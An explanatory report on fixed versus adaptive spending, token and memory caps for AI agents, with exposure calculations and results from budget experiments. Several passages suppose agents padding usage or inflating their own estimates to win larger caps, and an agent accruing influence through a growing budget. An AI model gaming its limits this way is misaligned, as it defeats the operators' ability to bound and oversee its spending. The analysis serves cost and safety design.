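# Fixed and Adaptive Resource Caps for AI Agents

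## What is a resource cap on an AI agent, and what can make it move?

A resource cap on an AI agent is a limit on what the agent may use up while it works. An agent here is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools. It might read a file, run a command or order something from a supplier, then look at the result and choose the next step. Each step uses resources, and nobody knows beforehand how many steps a job will take, so the people who run agents have good reason to set a limit.

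A fixed cap does not change in response to anything the agent does, though a person can still edit it. With an adaptive cap, a rule raises or lowers the limit in response to a signal, such as the size of the task or how much the agent spent last week.

### What an agent uses up

Resource use is usually measured in tokens, the short words or pieces of longer words that a language model reads or writes and that providers bill for. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. At every step, the software resends the whole history of the job to the model, so the model processes a long file opened at step three again at every later step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 software-repair problems and found that an agent used roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Most of the cost came from text the models read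 rather than text they wrote.

Tokens cost money, and some agents also spend money directly, on paid data or goods. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a separate budget for each resource an agent consumes. Their example allows 100,000 tokens, 50 requests to other software, 10 rounds of work and $5 of outside costs, and also limits web searches and computing time. The run ends as soon as any one of these budgets runs out.

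Agents use processor time and memory differently from tokens. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents over 144 task runs and found that processor use averaged under 14% of a single core. Memory use stayed near 185 megabytes but jumped for a second or two when the agent ran something heavy, such as a test suite, reaching about 4 gigabytes in the worst cases.

Without a cap, small costs can accumulate unnoticed. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 across 21 frameworks for building agents. In a typical case, a retry loop costs a few cents per attempt and runs until somebody notices. Khan searched public bug reports for overruns, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification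 for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their account is second-hand, so the exact sum should be treated with some caution.

### What happens at the limit

A cap can stop the agent, slow it down or make it ask a person.

Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and running programs, describes limits on a run's dollars, tokens or working time in *Budget*. Crossing any of them ends the run with no prompt offering to continue, and raising a limit requires editing the configuration file. Payment cards for agents can work the same way. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports that a human must create the agent card offered by the financial company Mercury, that the agent cannot raise its own limit, and that a purchase beyond the limit fails.

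An agent can spend slightly more than its cap even when the cap is a hard stop, because the software often can't determine the cost of a model's response until the response arrives. In the agent-building kit from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the response that reaches the dollar cap still completes. Spending can therefore exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. Anthropic advises users to leave headroom for this.

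Slowing a program at its limit suits processor time but not memory. Kubernetes is a system that many firms use to run software on groups of machines. According to its *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, a program that reaches its processor limit waits for its next turn and then continues, but if a program exceeds its memory limit, the system may kill one of its processes when memory runs short. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can then lose everything it had worked out so far. Slowing is also recommended for spending in AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, which has operators reduce the rate of requests as a daily budget runs down and keep the hard cutoff for individual runaway sessions.

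An agent can ask a person to approve its spending. *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a system in which the agent submits a spending request and receives a single-use card number only after the user approves the request in an app. This kind of approval allows one purchase without changing the cap. It also takes the user's attention, and Stripe plans to let people set limits within which the agent can act without further approval.

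Whichever response the operator chooses, the cap has to cover everything the agent starts. Many agents can start helper agents, and if each helper got its own copy of the allowance, ten helpers could spend ten times the allowance. Docker makes them share one allowance. *Concordat* (2026), which presents a programming library for agents, subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one; a later version fixed this. Khan tested a related bug, in which several helpers check the same counter at the same moment and all find money left. Spending exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, and in none of 30 trials with a counter that locks properly.

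The period a cap covers also matters. Docker's budget applies to a single session, and each new session starts with a full budget, so a firm that wants to know the most it can lose in a day needs a daily cap.

### What makes a cap move

An adaptive cap has a signal, an update rule and sometimes a ceiling that the cap may never pass. Google Cloud's quota adjuster is an example, although it serves cloud customers in general and was not designed around agents. Its signal is peak use, meaning whether a customer's use has come close to the quota over some period. If it has, the adjuster requests an increase, typically of 10 to 20 per cent. It never requests a decrease. The ceiling can come from Google, which sometimes cannot raise a quota past a certain value and refuses the request, or from the customer, who can set a manual cap that stops the adjuster from changing the quota. Without a ceiling,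 four raises of 20 per cent are enough to double a quota.

An update rule can also leave the last step to a person. A separate Google Cloud tool checks the past 30 days and, if use reached 80% of a limit at any point, makes a recommendation that a person can accept or ignore. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, customers can request a higher limit once they are using at least half of their current one.

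The choice of signal matters more than these details, and the signals in use are task size, past use and track record.

A task-fitted cap follows task size, meaning an estimate of what the job requires. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built one to defend against attackers who trick agents into wasting tokens. Controlling software outside the agent splits a job into a fixed set of subtasks before work starts. It gives each subtask a single grant of tokens, calculated from the size of the first request and a reference figure calibrated on harmless runs. The agent can retry or change its plan, but neither brings a new grant. An interrupted subtask can draw only on a shared recovery pool that never refills.

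A cap fitted to the task depends on an estimate of token use, which is hard to forecast. When Bai and colleagues had the same model attempt the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and the most extreme pairs differed by a factor of 30. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread of 1.34 times between reruns of an identical task description. Human judgement of difficulty helps only a little. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a professional and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About one in nine of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The agents' own forecasts correlated with their real use at 0.39 at best and were too low. A task-fitted cap therefore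 needs a generous margin, which also leaves room for waste.

A cap based on past use requires no forecast, since the accounts already record that use. It rises when the agent uses most of its current allowance, as Google's quotas do. But the agent may have used more than the work required, and it could keep its allowance high by padding, that is, by using or requesting more than it needs.

A record-following cap rises with a track record, meaning a history without violations. Such caps often rise in steps, called trust tiers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out tiers named Start, Build and Scale, each with a monthly spending cap. Anthropic also explains that customers who buy through Amazon's cloud can move up automatically as they build a history of paid invoices. That history is decent evidence that a customer pays reliably, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a limit ten times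 higher. In trust farming, someone exploits this difference by behaving well in small, cheap transactions to win a higher cap and then misusing it.

These signals differ in how much of them the agent produces. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the reference figure is fixed before the run, so the agent cannot change it. An agent that supplied its own estimate of the task could influence that figure. Past use and track record come entirely from the agent's own conduct.

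### A purchasing agent with $100 a day

A firm run largely by AI agents might have one agent that buys supplies and services for the rest. On an ordinary day, this agent needs to spend $40. On a rare busy day, such as when a machine breaks and a large order falls due together, it needs to spend $600. The firm starts it on a fixed cap of $100 a day. Card issuers already offer such limits. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, for example, includes limits on how much can be spent on a card, how often, and at which categories of merchant.

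Now suppose something goes wrong. A fraudster feeds the agent false invoices, or the agent starts ordering things that nobody wants. The time from the start of the misuse to the moment someone stops it is the detection lag, and in this firm it is three days. The most the firm can lose before then is its exposure:

exposure = daily cap × detection lag in days = $100 × 3 = $300.

The formula does not include the agent's normal spending, because misuse can use up the whole allowance every day. An agent that usually spends $40 therefore has the same exposure as one that usually spends $95 under the same cap. The formula also assumes that the cap holds, so the small overshoots described above add to the exposure. Catching misuse in half the time reduces exposure as much as halving the cap. With the eleven-day lag of the clarification loop, a cap of $100 a day would have limited the loss to $1,100.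 The reported bill averaged more than $4,000 a day.

If the cap changes during the lag, the exposure is the sum of each day's cap instead of a single cap multiplied by the number of days. Suppose the cap starts at $100 a day and rises by 20 per cent after every day on which the agent spends all of it. Misuse that uses up the allowance each day also raises the next day's cap, so over three days the caps are $100, $120 and $144, and the exposure is $364.

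A $100 cap blocks $500 of honest orders on a busy day. A fixed cap of $600 would let them through, but it would raise the exposure to $1,800 every day of the year. An adaptive cap might allow $600 on the busy day and stay at $100 otherwise. The 20 per cent rule is too slow for this, because it needs ten raises to get from $100 past $600, and the busy day would be over long before then. A rule that jumps straight to $600 would need a way to distinguish a real busy day from a fraud that resembles one.

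### Many agents and one budget

A cap that moves can change a firm's exposure, which is the amount it can lose in one episode. In an organisation of many agents, it also changes which of them can get things done. Suppose a firm has ten agents on $100 a day each. Nine caps stay fixed, and the tenth rises by 10 per cent a month because its agent always uses the full allowance. After a year, that agent has about $314 of a daily total of $1,214, so its share has grown from 10 to 26 per cent. Its money buys computing time, helper agents and the services of other departments, so more of the firm's activity now serves its jobs. Other agents also have a reason to bring it plans that need funding. The agent has gained influence through its growing budget, although no manager decided that its work had become more important.

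That argument is based on how budgets work in organisations, and no experiment on AI agents is cited here to support it. It also has limits. A cap only permits spending, so an agent that leaves most of its allowance unused has little effect. Raising a cap can also be justified. If the firm doubles its output, its purchasing agent should probably buy more, and keeping the old cap would penalise it for doing its job.

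So a firm has to know what makes a cap grow, and cannot settle the matter by forbidding growth. An agent trained or selected for finishing more work will tend to do better with a larger allowance, so the same process also reinforces whatever behaviour raises its cap, even if the agent doesn't plan this. That does no harm if only real need raises the cap. But if a convincing appearance of need raises it just as well, the rule rewards agents for appearing to need more, whether or not they do.

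## What does a fixed cap guarantee, and what does it cost?

Under a fixed cap, an agent gains nothing by appearing to need more. If the purchasing agent pads its orders on Monday, it still has $100 on Tuesday. The firm can also calculate its exposure before the agent starts work. That exposure is $300 whether the agent is careless, a fraudster has tricked it, or it is pursuing some aim of its own.

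Fixed caps also add up to a known total. Ten agents capped at $100 a day can together spend at most $1,000 a day, so a three-day lag puts at most $3,000 at risk. That holds even if all ten go wrong at once, which is a real possibility when they run on the same model and share its weaknesses. If the caps can rise, the firm has to add up their ceilings instead, and it can't calculate a maximum if there are no ceilings.

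The limit has to come from outside the agent, because agents are poor judges of when to stop. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict, at each step of a task, how much more they would need to spend, and whether they would warn the user when success looked unlikely. The agents were too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they would probably fail. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this (correlation of about 0.35), though training helped.

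To measure what outside limits save, Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. The pair tried each problem twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Without them, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, which suggests that a few runaway runs account for much of the saving. The pair solved 37 problems with the limits and 42 without. That gap could be chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems could also be too few to detect a real loss of that size. The limited agents could see their remaining budget as they worked, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the limits from the effect of knowing about them.

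### Budgets inside budgets

The $1,000 total holds only if agents cannot gain new allowances by creating new agents. Ye and Tan express this as a conservation law. For every resource, the amounts that all the agents use must sum to no more than the budget of the whole system:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Here c₁ is what the first agent uses, cₙ is what the last one uses, and B is the total budget.

One way to enforce the law is to take each child agent's allowance out of its parent's, as *Concordat* does. If the purchasing agent creates three helpers with $30 each, it keeps $10, and the four allowances still add up to $100. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for agents that create other agents, treats the child's allowance as a loan. The software refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the child retires. *Concordat* also forbids a child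 from having an unlimited budget for any resource on which its parent has a limit.

Software can also count an agent's use against every agent above it. In the system described in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a child's use counts against its own budget, its parent's and those of all the agents above them. A helper with a $50 limit would have to stop early if its parent's $100 had already run out. The system also prevents someone from saving a copy of an agent and later reviving it with its old budget, because the revived copy's budget has to fit within what its current parent has. Zhang applies these rules to model calls, tokens and computing time, and notes that the counters do not match the provider's bill.

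*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, uses both methods for money. It reserves a child agent's limits out of its parent's remaining budget and also deducts the child's purchases from the parent's budget. A person must approve every new child agent, and a parent agent cannot approve its child's requests.

Splitting a budget can leave each part too small to use. Khan ran three helpers at once, each of which had to reserve 31 units but spent 23. With a budget of 60 split three ways, each helper had 20 and none could start. When they shared the 60 through a properly locked counter, one could run. With a budget of 100 split three ways, all three ran and spent 69 in total. To reduce this waste, Ye and Tan propose holding back 10 to 15 per cent of the budget as a reserve and returning each agent's unspent budget to a shared pool.

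All these guarantees depend on accurate counting. In 50 trials of a three-agent research team, Ye and Tan found that the allowances never added up to more than the team's total. But one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, so overshoots are not always small. An early version of *Concordat* had a fault that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out.

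A stricter system can refuse a call before making it. Khan built software that reserves a deliberately high estimate of each call's cost, typically four to six times the real figure, and refuses the call if the estimate doesn't fit. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the software completed 22 tasks and refused 18, leaving about a fifth of the money unspent. The method still relies on the provider to report usage correctly. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the true usage, two-thirds of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, by 14 per cent on average. A firm should therefore check its own counter against the bill.

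### What a cap would have done in 63 overruns

Khan's catalogue of overruns gives some idea of what happens when no such limit works. It covers open-source projects for building agents, each with at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Khan chose projects that offered a budget setting or whose users had reported runaway costs, then searched their bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 confirmed overruns and 47 other entries, mostly missing features that developers had acknowledged or users had requested.

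Repeated retries were the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the software failed to record or show properly, 12 involved projects with no working overall budget, and 11 involved helper agents that overspent together. These counts are rough because a second person who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately with the first (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much more closely (0.84) on whether an entry described a bug, a developer's admission or a feature request.

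Khan does not count how many of the 63 overruns a hard cap would have stopped, but argues that a cap would have limited the loss in every group, since spending stops at the cap whatever started it. The fault would usually remain. For example, a retry loop under a $5 cap still fails and wastes up to $5. The lack of a cap was itself the fault only in the 12 entries without a working budget.

One user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days because of a software fault. A cap of $20 a day would have limited the loss to about $80, but it would also have interrupted any legitimate work that cost more than that.

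The cap also has to count the resource it is meant to limit. In Khan's tests, limits on the number of rounds let spending reach roughly 14 times the intended dollar cap in the worst case.

Khan found no cases where someone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is expected in a collection of complaints, because people don't file bug reports when a cap saves them money.

### The price of a tight cap and of a loose one

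The purchasing agent needs $40 on an ordinary day and $600 on a rare busy day. Any fixed cap has to serve both.

| Daily cap | Idle on an ordinary day | Unmet need on a busy day | Exposure over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 60% | $500 | $300 |
| $300 | 87% | $300 | $900 |
| $600 | 93% | $0 | $1,800 |

Whether the larger cap is worth having depends on how often busy days come and what a blocked order costs. Suppose each dollar of blocked orders costs the firm 30 cents in delays and lost sales. A busy day under the $100 cap then costs $150. The $600 cap avoids that cost but adds $1,500 to the loss from each episode of misuse. It pays for itself only if the firm has more than ten busy days for every episode. In general, a higher cap is worth having when

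busy days per episode of misuse > detection lag in days ÷ cost of each blocked dollar.

With these numbers, that is 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 busy days per episode. If the firm could catch misuse within a day, four would be enough. Faster detection therefore makes a generous fixed cap easier to justify.

The size of the increase doesn't affect the result of this formula, because each extra dollar of cap covers one more dollar of need and adds three dollars of exposure. If every busy day needs exactly $600, a middle cap such as $300 is never the cheapest choice, so the firm should either allow the full $600 or hold the agent to the $40 it needs on ordinary days. Real demand varies more than this, and a firm with many $200 days and few $600 days might choose $200.

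The firm could also keep the total fixed and let its agents share it. Suppose ten agents each need $40 on an ordinary day, and one day one of them needs $600. Together they need $960 that day, which fits within a shared budget of $1,000. The firm's total exposure is still $3,000, but a single bad agent could now cause all of it, whereas under separate caps it could cause only $300. It could also use up the money that the other nine need.

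### Memory caps for coding agents

The same problem is much sharper in computing. Zheng and colleagues measured memory use in 144 runs with no memory limit, covering 111 repair tasks with one model and 33 of the same tasks with another. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes and averaged 264, a ratio of 15.4. A cap set at the peak would leave over 90% of the memory idle, because the agent needs the peak amount less than 2% of the time. If the cap were set at the average, the system would kill the agent's programs during a burst.

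A single cap for every task also works poorly, because peak memory use ranged from 197 megabytes to about 4 gigabytes. Most runs contained a series of repeated tests, and memory from earlier attempts sometimes stayed in use, up to 502 megabytes in the worst case. A limit high enough for a task's first attempt could therefore kill a later one.

Repeating a killed agent's work takes a lot of time. Startup took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time, and a restarted agent may take a different route. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

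An unused memory reservation is more wasteful than an unused spending allowance. Money that the purchasing agent doesn't spend stays in the firm's account, so a loose spending cap costs the firm nothing until someone misuses it, but memory reserved for one agent is unavailable to others even when idle. A machine with 128 gigabytes can hold only 32 agents if each reserves 4 gigabytes, although 64 agents at rest would need about 12 gigabytes in total.

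Slowing agents when they reach the limit reduces the damage from a tight cap. Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded memory use of three agents that together needed about 1,233 megabytes, with only 1,100 available. Without control, the system killed one agent. When software slowed the two less important agents instead, all three finished, and the most important one took only 2.8% longer.

These findings come from one agent framework and one benchmark, so other kinds of agents may behave differently. The 15.4 ratio comes from a single run, and most tasks had smaller peaks. Zheng and colleagues inferred the effects of the two caps from their recordings rather than running agents under each cap and counting the failures. The basic pattern probably doesn't depend much on the model, because most of the large bursts came from programs the agents ran, such as test suites.

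### Who moves a fixed cap?

Few caps stay the same forever. If the purchasing agent keeps hitting its $100 limit, a manager will probably notice at the next review and raise it, and will likely look at the agent's past spending when choosing the new figure. The agent's behavior therefore affects even a fixed cap, through a person and after a delay. Fixed and adaptive caps differ in who changes the cap, in response to what signal, and how often.

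The frequency of reviews determines whether the cap can change while misuse is under way. With a review every 90 days and a detection lag of three days, about one episode in thirty would overlap with a review. In the others, the exposure is exactly $300. The rule that adds 20 per cent after every day of full spending raises the cap during every episode.

A slow review gives no protection if it relies on a poor signal. A manager who looks only at how much the agent spent is following the same rule as an automatic adjuster, just less often. A better review would check the spending against something the agent doesn't produce, such as the firm's sales or its machine repair records.

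Who is allowed to change the cap also matters. In *L3M*, a person makes the original grant and no agent can rewrite it. A firm run largely by agents might have another agent review its budgets, and that agent would rely partly on what the purchasing agent told it. The cap would then be adaptive in practice, even if the firm still called it fixed.

Emergency increases raise the same problem. If the manager approves any request up to $600 without checking it, a fraudster only has to get the agent to ask for an increase. The firm should then calculate its exposure from $600, not from the $100 cap.

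## Do agents do better when the cap fits the task?

A firm can also decide the emergency increase in advance. It gives the agent a low limit and, if the agent runs out before finishing, adds a set amount one time. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) tested this arrangement on coding agents against fixed limits and no limit.

### A low limit and one extension

Gao and Peng limited the number of turns, or steps, an agent could take. The model rereads the whole history at every turn, so cost grows faster than the number of turns. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model rereads one portion at the second turn, two at the third and so on, or about n²/2 portions over n turns. A run that is twice as long can therefore cost four times as much.

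The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests that check each fix. Gao and Peng drew 100 at random, keeping each project's share the same as in the full set, and gave them to three models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 4.1. They first ran each model without a turn limit, then set its limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those run lengths. Claude's limits were 44, 52 and about 64 turns, so three-quarters of its unrestricted runs had ended within about 64. Gemini's runs were shorter, and its limits were about 19, 28 and 44. After every tool result, the agent received a reminder of how many turns it had left.

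In the last arrangement, the agent's turn cap started at one percentile, and if the agent ran out, it received a message granting enough turns to reach the next. Claude, for example, got 52 turns and then 12 more if it needed them. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved, with the total cost in brackets.

| Limit on turns | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
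| None | 75 ($585) | 63 ($408) | 62 ($322) |
| 25th percentile | 60 ($313) | 26 ($51) | 49 ($120) |
| 50th percentile | 63 ($384) | 52 ($82) | 57 ($163) |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64 ($324) | 55 ($78) | 57 ($123) |
| 75th percentile | 71 ($447) | 65 ($129) | 57 ($198) |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70 ($387) | 64 ($98) | 59 ($174) |

The 75th-percentile limit cut costs by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT and 68% for Gemini. Claude solved four fewer problems, GPT five fewer and Gemini two more. Tighter limits did more harm, especially to Gemini, which submitted no fix for 63 of the 100 problems under its lowest limit. Starting at the 50th percentile and extending to the 75th saved a further 12 to 24% compared with the fixed 75th-percentile limit and changed no model's score by more than two problems. In the lower pair of settings, the extension saved 6 to 24%.

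The extension made the agents cheaper but had little effect on how many problems they solved. Gao and Peng ran each setting only once, so differences of two or three problems could easily be due to chance. They reran two problems ten times each. On one, Gemini succeeded 8 times with the 75th-percentile limit and 4 times with no limit. On the other, Claude succeeded 4 times with the extension and 2 times with a fixed limit of the same total. Neither difference was statistically significant.

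The limits also came from the same 100 problems that Gao and Peng used to test them. A firm with a new kind of work would have to guess its limits or pay for some unrestricted runs first.

### Why the same maximum costs less

The extra saving is a little puzzling, because both arrangements allow the same number of turns in total. Gao and Peng attribute it to a high fixed limit giving easy tasks more turns than they need. But an agent that finishes in 30 turns uses 30 whether its limit is 52 or 64. If agents ignored the limit, starting low and extending would cost the same as starting high. Unless the saving is due to chance, it must come from agents working differently when they see a lower limit.

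One of the reruns shows how this might happen. The task was to change several classes in Django, a web framework. With 64 turns from the start, Claude spent more than 30 writing and repairing one elaborate test script, and it ran out of turns before submitting a fix. With 52 turns, it changed the classes one at a time. It had finished the last one when the first allowance ended, and it used the extension for the final tests.

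Gao and Peng also estimated how the agents would have scored under the limits without reminders, by counting every success in the unrestricted runs that had gone past the limit as a failure. At the 75th percentile, Claude would have scored 63 without reminders and scored 71 with them. Gemini's scores were 54 and 65, and GPT's were 54 and 57. At the 25th percentile, Claude would have solved only 24 problems without reminders, against 60 with them, because an agent that can see the limit hurries to submit something before reaching it.

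### The same cap on newer runs

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested the 75th-percentile limit on runs of a newer model and got a much worse result. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified problems, then re-executed the recorded commands without calling the model, testing the unfinished fix and adding up the cost so far at each stage. On five sets of runs with the model Qwen3.6-27B, the limit cut costs by 13 to 21% and lowered the share of problems solved by 8 to 16 percentage points. If the agent submitted whatever fix it had when it reached the limit, the share solved fell by at most 4.3 points.

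The two studies agree more closely than this suggests. The recorded agents ran without a limit, so they never saw a reminder. The fair comparison is with Gao and Peng's estimates without reminders, in which Claude lost 12 points under the limit, Gemini 9 and GPT 8. The difference in savings is probably due partly to prices. In their main results, Yang and colleagues priced text that the provider had already processed at a tenth of the normal rate. Gao and Peng charged the full rate each time a model reread text, which makes the last turns of a long run look especially expensive.

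Yang and colleagues could not use replay to estimate how the extension rule affects cost. Replay works for a rule that only ends a run or picks an earlier fix, because the agent's behavior up to that point is unchanged. The extension rule sends the agent a message, which changes the rest of the run. A recording of an agent that never received the message can't show how it would have used 12 more turns. Estimating the effect would take new runs, so the only evidence for the further saving of 12 to 24% is still Gao and Peng's single experiment with 2025 models.

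OpenAI, which introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, audited it in February 2026 and said that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI's audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests probably matter less here than the training exposure, since Gao and Peng used the same problems in every setting. A model that has seen a fix before may need fewer turns to reproduce it, so a limit tuned on this benchmark could be too tight for unfamiliar work.

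Another problem with giving more turns to any agent that hasn't finished is that the extra turns go both to agents working on hard problems and to agents that keep checking a fix that is already complete. In the recordings, Qwen ran 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed, and these made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80 to 87% of cases, it then submitted the fix it already had.

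Yang and colleagues tried a rule based on progress instead, stopping the agent once its tests had passed twice on the same fix. On 386 new runs, this saved 23% and lost 1.0 point, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a loss of more than two points. Even when the agent's tests passed, the hidden tests failed in about 30% of runs.

### Who estimates the size of the task?

None of these limits fully fits the individual task. The percentile limits are fixed caps chosen for each model, and the extension applies only after a task has overrun its cap. Fitting a cap to a task from the start requires an estimate of how much the task will need.

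An agent may not be the best judge of the cap it needs, even though it is closest to the work. Lin and colleagues had five models estimate, as a range, how much more they would need at each step. The estimates fell short of the true need more often than they exceeded it, for every model on all four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, software repair, and managing stock in a simulated warehouse. In failed runs, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

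These predictions are still somewhat useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that the task was impossible saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Training also helped with the simpler question of whether a task could be finished, raising one small model's accuracy on the box puzzle from about 26% to about 90%. But even after further training, that model's predicted ranges contained the true remaining need only 47% of the time, and skills learned on one kind of task carried over poorly to another.

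Agents are also bad at recognising when they have done enough. When Qwen's tests first passed, Yang and colleagues asked it whether it wanted to submit its fix. It said yes in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. The fix already passed the hidden tests in 61 to 72% of the cases where Qwen carried on.

A cap based on the agent's own estimate would therefore usually be too low. But in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents did not get a larger budget for giving a higher estimate. If the estimate set the cap, an agent trained to finish tasks would do better by asking for more, so it might inflate its estimate before starting work.

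The firm could make the estimate itself from records of similar jobs. Lin and colleagues compared the agents' warehouse estimates with a simple projection that assumes resource use continues at its average rate so far. The agents predicted their storage needs better, especially early on. The projection was often about as good at predicting spending, so a firm may lose little by forecasting it without the agent. Neither method would help much with memory, because demand can jump for a second or two without warning.

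### Six problems and one allowance

A firm could avoid estimating what each task needs by giving the agent one allowance for a whole batch and letting it decide how to divide it. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, all sharing one budget. The models worked either without tools and with a budget of output tokens, or as agents with a budget of actions. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

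To see how much a better division could help, Wang and colleagues also ran each problem separately at several budget levels, five times each, then calculated the split that would have solved the most problems with the same total budget. Across six models and every combination of subject, budget and working method, this split beat the model's own division in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In programming without tools on the tight budget, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 of six problems with its own division, compared with 3.12 for the best split.

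No firm could reach that standard in practice, because it depends on knowing beforehand how each problem will turn out. An equal split is a more realistic comparison. On the looser budget without tools, it beat the models' own division for three of the six models according to Wang and colleagues' abstract, but four according to their results. On the tight budget, an equal split was sometimes useless. For example, it gave GPT-5.5 six tokens per abstract puzzle.

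With tight budgets, most agents failed problems they could have solved, mainly because they spent too much on others. Without tools, they spent between 21 and 53% of their output on the first problem in the list, although the order was random and an equal share would have been 17%. With looser budgets, the most common fault was giving up after some progress on a problem that the model had solved when it was its only problem. A model's general ability did not predict how well it divided a budget.

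A simple rule imposed from outside recovered some of the loss. Wang and colleagues required three of the models, working on the tight budget, to attempt every problem once before spending a second action on any of them. In some runs they also limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer. At least one version of the rule beat the model's own division of the budget in six of nine combinations of model and subject. Programming improved for all three models under both versions, but results in mathematics and puzzles were mixed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because a failure to compile quickly makes it clear that a program needs more work, while the flaws in a weak mathematical argument may be harder to notice. Firms whose tasks give that kind of feedback therefore have more to gain from a rule for dividing the budget.

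### Showing agents their budget

Gao and Peng's reminders suggest that agents use a limit better when they can see it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this directly on agents that search the web. Their software gave the agent initial advice on how to use its calls, then displayed how many it had used and how many remained after every search or page visit. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

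The effect on cost was larger. With the display and a budget of 10 searches and 10 page visits, Gemini answered 12.8% of questions correctly, about the same as without the display and with a budget of 100 of each. The cost per question was 31% lower. Without the display, raising the budget from 30 to 100 calls increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck, so it left most of the larger budget unused.

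Telling an agent its budget isn't always enough for it to finish tasks within that budget, at least with small models. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models everyday digital tasks in a simulated set of apps and stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model finished only 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%.

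Lamb and colleagues then trained the models under randomly chosen budgets, using rewards that penalised overspending in different ways. The best of these rewards clearly improved both the success rate within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget. The improvement carried over to budgets the models had not trained on and to a different set of tasks. Giving no reward for any run that overspent worked surprisingly well. Subtracting a point for overspending generally made agents more likely to stay within budget, but they finished fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

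Training on a budget also led the agents to make more calls to other software in each step when they had fewer steps. The trained agents averaged about 1.9 calls per step with a cap of 10 steps, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 with a cap of 32. This makes sense if steps are the scarce resource. But if the firm cares about the number of calls, a cap on steps won't limit them as tightly as it seems to.

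These experiments support showing agents their budget, and possibly training them on it, while still having software outside the agent enforce the cap, because none of the training methods kept every run within budget.

### What can an agent gain from one extension?

Gao and Peng's extension leaves an agent little to exploit, because its size is set beforehand and the agent can't argue for more. Claude gets the 12 extra turns only after using the first 52, for a maximum of 64 on any task, and the next task starts at 52 again. An agent that wastes turns to trigger the extension gets the same total as under a fixed limit of 64, with fewer turns left for the work.

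As with other emergency increases, the firm has to calculate its exposure from the higher cap. Cost can also rise faster than the number of turns. If it grows with the square of that number, 64 turns cost about 1.5 times as much as 52.

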